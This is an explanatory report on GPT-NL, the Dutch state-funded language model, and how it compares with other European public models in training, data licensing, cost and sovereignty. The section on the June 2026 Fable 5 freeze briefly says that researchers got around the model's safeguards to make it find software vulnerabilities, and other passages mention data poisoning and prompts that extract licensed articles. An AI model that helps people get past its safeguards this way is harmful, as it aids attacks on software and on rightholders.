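# GPT-NL and Europe's other publicly funded language models

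## What GPT-NL is and which models it is compared with

GPT-NL is a large language model for Dutch and English. Three Dutch public institutions are building it: TNO, the national organisation for applied research; SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes; and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), which examines evidence in criminal cases. The Dutch state has put €13.5 million into the project. Other European language models funded wholly or partly with public money include Sweden's GPT-SW3, Finland's Poro and Viking, Switzerland's Apertus, and EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM, which the European Union has supported. Observers disagree about whether a state should spend such money on its own model, on a share in a European one, or on adapting open models that others have trained.

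A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A 26B model has 26 billion of them. Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. In an example from slides the GPT-NL team presented in March 2026, the base model is asked when *The Godfather* came out, answers 1972 and then goes on listing later years. Instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and answers, corrects this. Instead of starting from scratch, a developer can also take an existing open model and pre-train it further on new text, for instance in Dutch, which is called continued pre-training.

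An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, whether or not its training data is public. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and logs. A "sovereign" model is at least one that a state or its institutions can run and change without a foreign supplier's consent, but people differ on what else the term requires.

The projects also follow different rules about data. Article 4 of the 2019 EU copyright directive lets developers mine any text they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right (here called the opt-out rule). GPT-NL uses a stricter rule, permission-only data, which requires text to be in the public domain, openly licensed or licensed by its owner. The GPT-NL team and others compare models using EuroEval, a public benchmark suite for European languages, including Dutch.

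### How TNO and its partners trained GPT-NL

TNO announced GPT-NL on 2 November 2023 in *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023), presenting it as a way to strengthen Dutch digital sovereignty. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy funds the project through the Netherlands Enterprise Agency, according to TNO's *GPT‑NL*, the project's main web page. The team is small, about 25 people spread over several organisations. In TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), product manager Saskia Lensink calls the project's €13.5 million a starting budget that forced the team to make choices.

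One of those choices was the size of the model. *System Architecture Document* (de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team judged models of around 7B parameters too weak for its purposes and models of 70B or more too large for its computers. Those purposes were fairly narrow, namely summarising texts, simplifying them, and answering questions from documents that the user supplies. A well-known rule for dividing a fixed amount of computing between parameters and training text gave a size of about 40B. The team went lower because that rule counts only the computing used in training, and a smaller model needs less computing each time it is used. The final model has 26,034,640,896 parameters.

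Pre-training started on 16 June 2025 on Snellius, the national supercomputer that SURF runs, and continued intermittently until December. It had three main passes over the data and a shorter final phase, called annealing, meant to favour the better sources. de Oliveira Filho and colleagues report 560 billion tokens for the first pass, 520 billion for each of the next two and 379 billion for annealing. That adds up to 1.98 trillion, which they give as 1.9 trillion. The GPT-NL slides give rounder figures of about 540 billion per pass and 1.8 trillion in all. The end date is also uncertain, since the slides give 15 December and the training document gives 31 December, although the document's cover is dated 22 December.

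A single training pass could include the same text several times. When training began, the team had about 21 billion Dutch tokens out of 363 billion, so it repeated the Dutch texts nearly seven times to bring Dutch up to a quarter of the first pass. More Dutch text arrived during that pass, including newspaper archives under an agreement with the Dutch news publishers, and from the second pass on the team had 61 billion Dutch tokens. It then used the older Dutch texts once per pass and the new ones a little under three times. By the document's own counts, Dutch made up about 23% of the tokens over the whole run and English about 55%, with the rest being code and other languages. The team had aimed for 35% Dutch in the annealing phase, but the reported counts for that phase work out to 19%.

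TNO's sources conflict on two further points. The first is the number of chips. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues give the number of "nodes" (servers with four Nvidia H100 chips each) as 220 at the start of their chapter on pre-training, and as 202 a little further down. Either number would mean more than 800 chips. But in section 2.3, where they list the settings of the run, they give 22 nodes and 88 chips. The appendix on Snellius mentions reservations of up to 22 nodes, and the slides also give 88 chips. The batch size in section 2.3 is consistent with this, since 704 text sequences at a time works out to eight per chip. So 88 is almost certainly right, and the larger numbers look like typing errors.

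The other conflict concerns the design. The same chapter opening says the architecture is based on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. Section 2.3 says it is based on Meta's Llama 3, which the team chose because the design had proved itself, training software supported it well, and it resembled the design of OLMo, an American open model whose code the team wanted to build on. Section 2.3 deserves more trust than the passing mention in the chapter opening because it explains the choice, and the slides also name Llama 3.

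GPT-NL uses Meta's architecture but not its weights. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has (48 in this case), how wide they are, and which operations they perform in which order. Meta has published it, and anyone may use it. The weights are numbers set during training, and they hold whatever a model has picked up from its training text, including copyrighted passages and personal data. TNO says it trained GPT-NL from scratch, starting with random weights, because a model that starts from someone else's weights can inherit data of unknown origin. The team also built its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so that Dutch words would break into fewer pieces.

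GPT-NL's training after pre-training was modest. The GPT-NL team describes three usual steps after the base model: instruction tuning, then tuning to human preferences such as tone and safety, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In 2025 the team concentrated on instruction tuning, which took 32 chips about twelve hours for one pass over some 170 million tokens. Annotators wrote roughly 10,000 of the examples specially for GPT-NL, a set the team calls quite small. The model could also process only 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, at a time, though the training document describes a method for extending this limit to 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

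### Where GPT-NL stands in December 2026

The first version, GPT-NL 1.0, came out as a beta for selected partners in February 2026, which the KB, the Dutch national library, describes as a soft launch. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reported that five organisations had been running feasibility studies since late February, with ten planned by the spring. The first studies covered a chatbot that nearly thirty municipalities use, a tool that helps civil servants write clearer letters, a digital assistant for government information, forensic classification at the NFI, and work at TNO with sensitive documents. In April the government reported that the Ministry of the Interior was leading the work (Digital Government, *GPT-NL preparing for next phase*, 2026). The original grant had come from Economic Affairs. The KB joined in June (CENL, *KB Becomes Launching Partner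 of GPT-NL*, 2026), and in November TNO wrote about a newsroom trial at the publisher DPG Media.

In its February report, TNO expected the wider release, for researchers as well as paying organisations, in the second half of 2026, and R&D manager Frank Brinkkemper spoke of the autumn. As far as TNO's website shows, it had not happened by early December. In late November, the TNO project page still referred readers to the February report for GPT-NL's current status. Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), a September interview with the team, discusses cooperation with companies and government bodies at length but mentions no release. In the interview, the team said that it does not intend GPT-NL to compete with the largest international models and that it sees the model's strength in specialised uses for organisations that want control over their data.

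Part of the training data, however, is already public. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) presents the openly licensed portion, which anyone can download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a licence that requires only attribution. TNO planned to publish descriptions of the copyrighted material but not the texts. Outsiders can therefore inspect much of GPT-NL's training data but can't download the model, which is the reverse of the usual situation with open-weight models. The weights will be released under a controlled licence because TNO wants to know who is using the model, so that it can tell them about changes, for example after a data owner withdraws.

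### The other models

GPT-SW3 is the oldest of the group. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, built it with the research institute RISE and the research programme WASP. In their 2023 paper, Ariel Ekgren and colleagues describe a family of models with 126 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained the models from scratch on 320 billion tokens of Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic, English and code, about a sixth of what GPT-NL processed. Selected Nordic organisations had access first, and AI Sweden opened the models to everyone in late 2023. AI Sweden has since joined OpenEuroLLM.

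Silo AI, then a private company in Helsinki, and the University of Turku developed the first Poro with the EU-funded language project HPLT. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (Luukkonen et al., 2024) describes how they dealt with a shortage of text much like the Dutch one. They had only about 32 billion tokens of Finnish, so they trained on these four times and mixed them with far more English and code, for a total of one trillion tokens. The public contribution was largely computing time on LUMI, the European supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland.

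Viking, from the same makers, extended the approach to Danish, Swedish, Norwegian and Icelandic. It comes in three sizes, 7B, 13B and 33B, and was trained on two trillion tokens, according to the model cards. The 7B version appeared in May 2024. That summer the American chip company AMD bought Silo AI, which had been a standard example of European AI. For Poro 2, Silo AI's researchers and the Turku group adapted Meta's Llama instead of training a model from scratch again.

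EuroLLM is designed to cover all 24 official EU languages and eleven others. Its builders include the translation company Unbabel, Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, and the universities of Edinburgh and Amsterdam. The project received EU research funding and computing time on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona. The 9B model dates from December 2024 and the finished 22B model from a year later. Both were trained on about four trillion tokens of text. The 22B model is the closest in size to GPT-NL among the European models.

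OpenEuroLLM is the largest collaboration of the group, with twenty partners and a budget of €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the EU's Digital Europe programme. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project and co-leads it with Silo AI, now part of AMD. The other partners are universities, research institutes, companies and four supercomputing centres. Work began in February 2025. Early results included 38 small reference models, one per language, each with about two billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The first substantial model, Prelude 9B, was released at the beginning of December 2026. WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026) reports that the partners released the weights together with the training code, the logs and a large part of the training data. Prelude is therefore close to fully open, but some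 of its training data was not released. The project's bigger training run is for a 32B model.

Apertus comes from the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8B and 70B, after training it on 15 trillion tokens, more than seven times GPT-NL's total. About 40% of the text is in languages other than English, and the developers say it covers more than a thousand languages. They published the weights, the code and the means to rebuild the training data. Their rule for collecting data was stricter than ordinary web scraping but looser than GPT-NL's. They used public web text without asking each owner, but removed sites that had told AI crawlers to stay away, including pages collected before the owner objected.

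The table puts the models side by side. "Unpublished" means that the developers never gave a figure for the cost of the model itself.

| Model | Builder | Funding | Parameters | Tokens | Languages | Data rule | Licence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NL | TNO, SURF, NFI | €13.5M, Dutch state | 26B | 1.98T (slides: 1.8T) | Dutch, English | Permission-only | Controlled licence planned | Beta with pilot partners; no public release |
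| GPT-SW3 | AI Sweden, RISE, WASP | Swedish public and foundation money; total unpublished | 126M to 40B | 320B | Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic, English | Web text and existing collections | AI Sweden's own licence | Open to all since 2023 |
| Poro (first) | Silo AI, University of Turku, HPLT | Private money, EU project, LUMI time; total unpublished | 34B | 1T | Finnish, English | Existing datasets, largely web text | Apache 2.0 | Released; Poro 2 followed |
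| Viking | Silo AI, University of Turku, HPLT | As for Poro; total unpublished | 7B, 13B, 33B | 2T | Nordic languages, English | Existing datasets, largely web text | Apache 2.0 | Released from 2024 |
| EuroLLM | Unbabel, Instituto Superior Técnico, Edinburgh, Amsterdam and others | EU research money, MareNostrum 5 time; total unpublished | 9B, 22B | About 4T each | 24 EU languages and 11 others | Filtered web text and translations | Apache 2.0 | Both sizes released |
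| OpenEuroLLM | 20 partners under Charles University | €37.4M, of which €20.6M from the EU | 9B (Prelude); 32B run | 100B for each small reference model | EU languages and several others | Open data as far as possible | Weights, code, logs and much of the data public | Prelude 9B released December 2026 |
| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS | Swiss public money; total unpublished | 8B, 70B | 15T | Over 1,000 | Web text, minus sites that opted out | Apache 2.0 | Released September 2025 |

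### Links between the projects

The projects overlap, because Dutch institutions have worked on the European models while the Netherlands also pays for a national one. SURF helped to build GPT-NL and runs the computer that trained it. It is also one of the four supercomputing centres in OpenEuroLLM, where its staff work on training. Eindhoven University of Technology is another Dutch partner in OpenEuroLLM, and the University of Amsterdam took part in EuroLLM.

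In its early days, the GPT-NL team was in contact with AI Sweden and Silo AI, which had already done much of what the team was about to attempt. Both are now part of OpenEuroLLM. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues also cite EuroLLM as an example for their handling of data. Its developers had raised the share of high-quality text in the last tenth of pre-training, and GPT-NL's annealing phase follows the same idea.

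The next version may move further away from being a purely national model. TNO is looking into a stronger, multilingual successor, and the roadmap in the GPT-NL slides lists "GPT-EU 2+" after the wider release of version 1.0.

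## The case for a national model built from scratch

Much of the public case for GPT-NL comes from Saskia Lensink, its product manager; Selmar Smit, the TNO manager who founded it; and Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University and partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, who advised on its legal set-up. None of them is a neutral observer. They argue that a Dutch model protects its users if a foreign supplier withdraws, that organisations can run it on their own servers, and that building it keeps skills in the country and gives the Netherlands something to bargain with. They also say that its training data is known and lawful, and that the people who supply text get a fair return.

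### If a foreign supplier withdraws

In TNO's February report, Moerel points out that European governments and companies run largely on cloud platforms, office software and AI tools from outside Europe. She wants Europe to build some of its own infrastructure and stay in global networks without depending on any single supplier. Lensink says people often ask her whether GPT-NL might one day end up in American hands. She answers that public organisations stand behind it and that "TNO will never become American".

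The worry became concrete in June 2026, when the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two new models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners three days earlier, on 9 June. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

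The freeze lasted just under three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable came back worldwide the next day, while Mythos returned in stages, beginning with US organisations that the government had approved on 26 June. In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems on its own initiative, tell the authorities about malicious use, and help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

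The practical damage was probably small, because Fable had been out for only three days and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models. But the episode showed that Washington can cut off foreign users overnight and is willing to do it.

A downloaded open model would have kept a service running as well as GPT-NL would. The order worked because Anthropic controls access to Fable and could switch it off. Nobody else can switch off a copy of a model that an organisation runs on its own servers, whether the weights came from TNO, Zurich or Meta. In June 2026 a Dutch ministry could have downloaded Apertus or EuroLLM that same afternoon, whereas only pilot partners could use GPT-NL. None of these models would have replaced Fable's abilities. TNO (2026) also notes that an open model is not enough to switch suppliers, since the user still needs alternatives to the commercial software around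 it.

GPT-NL's terms are stricter than those of Apertus in one respect. If a data owner withdraws, TNO may need every customer to move to a newer version, while Apertus's Apache 2.0 licence has no such requirement. The advantage of a national model comes later, when a downloaded model is out of date. If a foreign government stopped the developer from publishing a successor, or the developer lost interest, a country with its own team could still develop new models, as long as somebody kept paying the team. Moerel herself complains that the Netherlands often finds money to start such projects but much less to continue them.

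### Confidential work, skills and bargaining power

Vels (2025), in *Founder GPT-NL*, notes that companies and government agencies sometimes need a language model for sensitive documents such as police reports. Frank Brinkkemper, the project's R&D manager, gives secure use on an organisation's own servers as one of five reasons to join the pilots. TNO has the same need. Its internal motto is "Copilot, unless", so staff use Microsoft's assistant by default, and it is trying GPT-NL for the exceptions. But any capable open-weight model can run on a closed server, and the NFI already analyses evidence with other models and is now testing GPT-NL against them. Confidentiality is therefore a much weaker reason to train a new model than to avoid hosted services.

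The argument about skills depends more on building from scratch. Adapting someone else's model teaches a team little about assembling two trillion tokens or keeping a training run going for months. Brinkkemper disagrees that the Netherlands lacks people who can do this. The team also gained legal experience. It told Privacy First that the Dutch data protection authority cites GPT-NL in discussions of what privacy law allows, and that the French authority, CNIL, adjusted its guidance in light of the project. A European project could teach much of the same, though, and SURF's staff already work on training in OpenEuroLLM.

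Moerel makes the bargaining argument most forcefully. Morrison Foerster (2026) quotes her as saying, "You need to build technology yourself, otherwise you remain dependent on foreign suppliers", and she adds that a dependent customer has no negotiating position. She gives no example of the Dutch state getting better terms because of GPT-NL. That seems unlikely with suppliers of the most capable models, since Smit was aiming for about the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The argument is more plausible for narrower work. The Ministry of the Interior is comparing GPT-NL's answers with those of the commercial model in its digital assistant, and if GPT-NL does well enough, the ministry can threaten to switch.

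### Which texts GPT-NL admits

GPT-NL differs most from other models in that its training data is known. Smit told Vels that large companies and governments use models that are "not in line with our legislation", and that with proper enforcement GPT-NL would be "pretty much the only party allowed on the Dutch market". Lensink made a more cautious argument in a talk described in IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026). She pointed to the growing number of copyright lawsuits against AI developers and to data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious text where developers will collect it. Because the team started from scratch, it could trace and justify each source.

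Under the permission-only rule, public-domain text and text with its owner's written consent were the easy cases. Open licences took more work, which *GPT-NL Public Corpus* describes. Many owners use one of the several Creative Commons licences. The law is unclear on whether a language model counts as an adaptation of its training text. The team assumed that it does and considered what each licence would then require.

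On that assumption, the team cannot use works whose licences forbid adaptations. It also cannot use works whose licences forbid commercial use, because TNO wants to sell access to the model, or works under "share-alike" licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. That leaves public-domain text and text under two Creative Commons licences: CC-0, which waives all rights, and CC-BY, which requires only attribution. For code, the team accepted only a few common licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0.

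The team excluded Wikipedia because its share-alike terms might extend to the model. If they did, TNO would have to let anyone copy GPT-NL for free, leaving little licence revenue to share with publishers. The team instead used Wikidata, a database of facts under CC-0. It turned entries into Dutch sentences with scripts and had Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, rewrite them. This produced 1.3 billion tokens of text, which the team rates as lower in quality than human writing. The permission-only rule covered the facts from Wikidata but not the data Microsoft had used to train Phi-4.

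The team had a different reason for leaving out most of the data from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies much of the public web. Under the opt-out rule, an owner can reserve mining rights in any machine-readable form. Common Crawl respects one common form, a file called robots.txt, but the team knew of no ready-made tool that could find all the others with an acceptable error rate.

The GPT-NL team searched seven of Common Crawl's collections for openly licensed pages. A tool developed with the Dutch Language Institute and KU Leuven found about 2.8 billion Dutch tokens under Creative Commons licences of all kinds. The team then removed text with unsuitable licences, kept only sites that state their licence in a header or footer, and checked the largest sites by hand. This left only 37 million words. Some of the loss comes from excluding share-alike text, and some from excluding pages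 whose licence was uncertain, since a CC-BY notice at the foot of a page sometimes covers only the icons.

The resulting public corpus has about 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 48 billion of mainly German and Danish, and 232 billion of code. Municipal council documents supply 14.1 billion of the Dutch tokens. Together with government announcements and other state documents, court rulings and parliamentary papers, they make up almost two thirds of the Dutch text. Another 6.2 billion tokens are machine translations of English and Spanish YouTube transcripts. The KB and several archives contributed older books, newspapers and letters. School materials supply only about 30 million tokens. The team acknowledges that the corpus has little recent information about the world, and it relied on about 25 billion additional Dutch tokens of licensed text to fill the gap.

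### What the publishers agreed to

Most of that licensed text comes from newspapers. In July 2025 TNO reached an agreement with members of NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of private Dutch news publishers. These publishers, which include DPG Media and Mediahuis, opened archives from over 30 national and regional titles, and the news agency ANP joined them. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) puts the contribution at more than 20 billion tokens. TNO calls the deal the first in the world between an AI developer and a country's news publishers as a group.

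The publishers worried about what would happen to their articles inside a model. According to Computer Weekly, GPT-NL therefore includes technical measures to stop users from extracting licensed articles with clever prompts. Stefan Heijdendael, who advises NDP on AI, told Vels that NDP's members spend €400 million a year on journalists' salaries, and that AI companies could use journalists' own work to drive them out of the market.

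Computable reports that a data supplier first agrees on licence terms, which can let it keep ownership of the text, then signs a contract and uploads the text through a secure link. The developers remove personal data. The supplier may also join the Content Board, a consortium of data providers that has a say in the project. The KB has been a member since 2024.

TNO first planned to let suppliers leave at any time, but it could not retrain the model for every departure. Now, when a supplier leaves, TNO either takes steps to keep that supplier's text out of the model's answers or keeps paying the supplier until a new version comes out. The terms are public and the same for all suppliers.

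Publishers receive nothing in advance. In slides from September 2025, the GPT-NL team said that buying licences up front would cost millions of euros that it did not have. Instead, half of the revenue from commercial licences goes to the owners of the data, and the other half pays for further work on GPT-NL. The published terms specify net revenue, so the amount shared also depends on which costs are deducted.

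Suppose GPT-NL earns €2 million a year in net licence revenue. Data owners would then share €1 million. Even if news publishers received all of it, that would be 0.25% of what they spend on journalists' salaries, or roughly €33,000 for each of 30 titles. To cover 1% of the salaries, GPT-NL would need €8 million in net revenue every year, well over half of its starting budget.

### Keller's objections and the replies

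Paul Keller made the main criticism of this arrangement in *GPT-NL respects copyright* (Open Future, 2026), written after the Fable freeze set off a debate in the Netherlands about GPT-NL. He shares the project's aim of supporting those who produce information, but argues that its method defeats that aim.

Keller's legal objection is that GPT-NL goes well beyond what copyright law requires and follows "rules that resemble how many rightholders would prefer copyright law to be". The opt-out rule covers commercial models too, so the project could lawfully have used far more text. GPT-NL declined most of that text, which reduced the variety of its data as well as the amount. One EU-funded web collection holds more than 150 billion Dutch tokens, about two and a half times what GPT-NL had. Keller finds the exclusion of Wikipedia especially hard to understand, because he thinks share-alike terms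 almost certainly don't apply to a model's weights. He blames the data rule for GPT-NL's weak test scores, but grants that his comparison with Apertus cannot prove it.

The project's publications contain a partial answer. The team doubts that developers can detect every valid opt-out. Apertus's developers, for example, could have missed owners who objected in a form they did not check. The team also designed GPT-NL to work from documents that the user supplies, so it needs less knowledge of its own. It told Privacy First that it kept to its principles despite knowing that more data often improves performance. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they don't support Smit's stronger claim that GPT-NL would be nearly alone on the market if the state enforced the law, because the opt-out rule is part of that law.

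Keller's financial objection is that the publishers' half may be "50% of next to nothing" if few organisations buy the model. On the figures assumed above, he is right unless sales are much larger. He adds that only well-organised owners can negotiate such a deal, and that it is still unclear whether the journalists who wrote the articles will see any of the money. TNO replies that it is building a partnership with its data suppliers, not a profit machine. The publishers value the agreement for more than the income. Rien van Beemen, NDP's chair, says it sets a precedent that will strengthen journalism in the long run. That precedent has value only if larger developers follow it, and Keller expects them never to enter a deal like this voluntarily.

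Keller therefore proposes a levy on the revenue from all commercial use of models trained on publicly available information. GPT-NL's scheme already resembles one, he argues, since it pools the money and pays out when the model earns revenue. But a contract binds only those who sign it, while a law could reach the companies that earn the most. At an assumed rate of 1%, a levy would raise the same €1 million as in the example once sales across the market reached €100 million. He would also spend the proceeds more widely, on public-interest media, heritage institutions, open platforms and public AI infrastructure.

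In return, owners would lose the right to opt their work out of training. Keller would replace that right with a right to payment that nobody can waive, and owners could still sell exclusive licences for the use of their texts when a model answers questions. He reports that rightholders have so far opposed such proposals. NDP's comments on GPT-NL are consistent with that opposition. Van Beemen objects that big technology companies trained on news articles "without permission or payment", and a levy would address only the lack of payment.

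## The case for sharing a European model or adapting an open one

A country can train a language model jointly with others, pooling money, data and computing as EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM do, or it can adapt an open-weight model to its own language. Supporters of pooling still want Europe to train models from scratch, but not one country at a time, while supporters of adaptation doubt that a small language needs a new model.

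### Pooling across Europe

Much of the work behind a language model is the same whatever languages it covers, so a joint project needs to do it only once. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) reports that the partners catalogued training datasets and put copies on several European supercomputers, so that teams need not collect and store the same text twice. The partners also worked with EuroLLM to generate synthetic training text for many languages at once, because most European languages do not have enough real text.

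The project also trained a range of 2B-parameter models on four trillion tokens each to find out how much of each language to include in the training data. By a standard estimate of training compute (6 × parameters × tokens), each of these test models took about 4.8 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly a sixth of GPT-NL's entire pre-training (about 3 × 10²³). GPT-NL's own run took half a year, so its team had little capacity for tests of that size.

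The OpenEuroLLM partners trained Prelude 9B on about ten trillion tokens, using 1,024 chips of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, according to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*. That comes to about 5.4 × 10²³ operations, 1.8 times GPT-NL's total, but the model is a third of the size and therefore cheaper to run. The budgets also favour pooling. The Dutch state's €13.5 million for GPT-NL is more than a third of the €37.4 million shared by all twenty OpenEuroLLM partners, which may not include their supercomputer time.

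TNO itself has supported joint European work in a report for the Ministry of the Interior. *Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid* (van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues, 2026) states that Europe is well placed to build open base models and counts OpenEuroLLM among the EU's useful investments. It cites a 2025 article by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues that calls open-source AI made in the EU "a good idea". But it adds that a European origin guarantees little, since foreign companies can buy European developers, as AMD did with OpenEuroLLM's co-leader Silo AI. AMD could not take Prelude back, however, because the OpenEuroLLM consortium released it under the Apache 2.0 licence.

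Pooling resources has not ended the shortage of computing power. The project has secured time on four large European supercomputers, but in March 2026 its coordinator, Jan Hajič of Charles University, still named "securing more compute for creating the final models" as a major challenge.

Small languages also get a small share of a pooled model's training data. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of Prelude's mix, and about 34 other languages share the rest. An even split would give each of them about 59 billion tokens, whereas GPT-NL processed about 455 billion tokens of Dutch, counting repeats. Dutch probably gets more than an even share, since it has more text than most of the 34. OpenEuroLLM warns, however, that Prelude performs best in languages with plenty of text, and its detailed evaluations cover German, Norwegian and Finnish but not Dutch. The best evidence in Prelude's favour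 is that it ranks among the strongest of the open models the project tested on multilingual benchmarks. Finland's experience also suggests that training on English text and mathematics improves a model's performance in a small language more than one might expect.

### How Finland adapted Llama

The makers of Poro trained their first model from scratch and later switched to adapting existing ones. Training the first Poro took about 2 × 10²³ operations, and only 13% of the tokens were Finnish, according to *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*. For Poro 2, released in June 2025, the developers started from two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. In *Continued Pretraining*, Zosa, Luoma and colleagues (2025) explain that training a new model often costs too much, while a strong existing model can learn a language with a fraction of the computing and fairly little text.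 They work for AMD and demonstrate the method on AMD chips, so they have an interest in its success, but they also report what went wrong.

In the team's early trials to choose a model, skill in English predicted eventual Finnish better than anything else did, so Llama 3.1 8B adapted better than multilingual models with weaker English. The team chose it even though its tokenizer cuts Finnish words into more pieces than the first Poro's did, which means the same text needs more computing and less of it fits into the model at once.

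The Finnish team next had to choose its mix of training text. A model that trains mainly on a new language tends to lose earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix in text similar to the model's original training data. Meta has not published Llama's training data, so the team had to guess what it contained. Its first mix was 70% Finnish, 25% English, 4% code and 1% translated sentence pairs. After 50 billion tokens, the 8B model had gained about six points on Finnish tests and lost about ten on English ones, with the worst losses in mathematics. When the team replaced the code with the same amount of mathematics, the model kept most of its mathematical ability in English and improved at mathematics in Finnish, even though the added material was mainly English.

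The team also tried training on the Finnish text two or three times. Repetition can help when text is scarce and a developer is training from scratch, as with GPT-NL and the first Poro. In Poro 2 it brought no reliable gain in Finnish, and the English scores kept falling. The final mix came to 165 billion tokens, about a twelfth of what GPT-NL processed. It was 30% Finnish (50 billion tokens), 30% English, 30% code and 10% mathematics.

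The developers then instruction-tuned the models. Few Finnish examples existed, so they used the first Poro, which they had built from scratch, to translate English requests, and had Llama 3.3 70B write answers in Finnish. Adding English examples brought the total to 1.4 million, compared with roughly 10,000 that annotators wrote specially for GPT-NL. Finally, they tuned the models on a smaller set of preferred and rejected answers.

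Zosa and colleagues compared the models with their starting points before instruction tuning:

| Test (higher is better) | Llama 3.1 8B | Poro 2 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Poro 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish average | 39.2 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 64.2 |
| English average without mathematics | 64.3 | 63.2 | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| English mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.0 | 54.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| Translation average | 43.0 | 50.1 | 49.7 | 52.4 |
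| Code, first attempt (HumanEval) | 36.0 | 31.1 | 57.3 | 48.8 |

The smaller model improved far more in Finnish because it started with so little. Both sizes got worse at code, although code made up nearly a third of the training mix. The Finnish tests are machine translations of English ones, so they measure general knowledge and reasoning in Finnish better than knowledge of Finland.

The largest loss in the table, 23 points in English mathematics for the 8B model, may be a mistake. *Enabling Language-specific Reasoning in Multilingual Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Hakala, Luoma and colleagues, 2026) later reported only 50.3 for Llama 3.1 8B on the same test, below Poro 2's 54.6. Llama's original score of 78.0 may belong to the instruction-tuned version. In the newer comparison, Poro 2 8B is slightly ahead of Llama in English overall.

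Poro 2 also lost Llama 3.1's ability to process 128,000 tokens at a time, because the team had trained it on stretches of about 8,000. Hakala and colleagues easily restored this ability by training the model on four billion more tokens. At full length, the new model scored 51 on a Finnish test to Llama's 41, and 57 on the English version to Llama's 63.

They also trained the 8B model to reason through mathematics in Finnish. It solved 52% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, when they were translated into Finnish. Another adaptation of Llama, by the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 5%. The team made the Finnish training examples by translating English ones with another DeepSeek model, so the project depended on Chinese as well as American technology.

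The Finnish group is still involved in training models from scratch, since Silo AI and Turku also work on OpenEuroLLM. In August, AMD's *Extending Context and Exploring Multilingual Reasoning with Poro 2 Long* (2026) announced a Poro 3 for later in the year. AI Sweden has also tried both routes, training GPT-SW3 from scratch and later training Meta's Llama 3 8B further on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish text.

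### What adaptation saves

The same estimate, 6 × parameters × tokens, allows a rough comparison. For Poro 2 it covers only the added training, and for every model it leaves out trial runs and instruction tuning.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Relative to GPT-NL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 2 8B, added training | 8B | 165B | 7.9 × 10²¹ | about 1/40 |
| Poro 2 70B, added training | 70B | 165B | 6.9 × 10²² | just under 1/4 |
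| First Poro | 34B | 1T | 2.0 × 10²³ | about 2/3 |
| GPT-NL | 26B | about 1.9T | 3.0 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Prelude 9B | 9B | about 10T | 5.4 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 70B | 15T | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 21 |

If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs €3 an hour, GPT-NL's pre-training would take about 208,000 chip-hours and cost €625,000, less than 5% of its starting budget. On 88 chips it would take about 100 days, which is plausible given the interruptions. At the same rates, Poro 2's added training would cost about €145,000 for the 70B model and €17,000 for the 8B one.

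On these assumptions, a Dutch team that adapted Llama would have saved about half a million euros in computing, but it would still have had to pay for staff, data and legal advice. The larger benefit is that somebody else has already paid for the original training. At the same rates, a model like Apertus 70B would cost about €13 million to train, nearly all of GPT-NL's starting budget. Meta reports a similar number of training tokens for Llama 3.1, so the 70B version would cost about as much.

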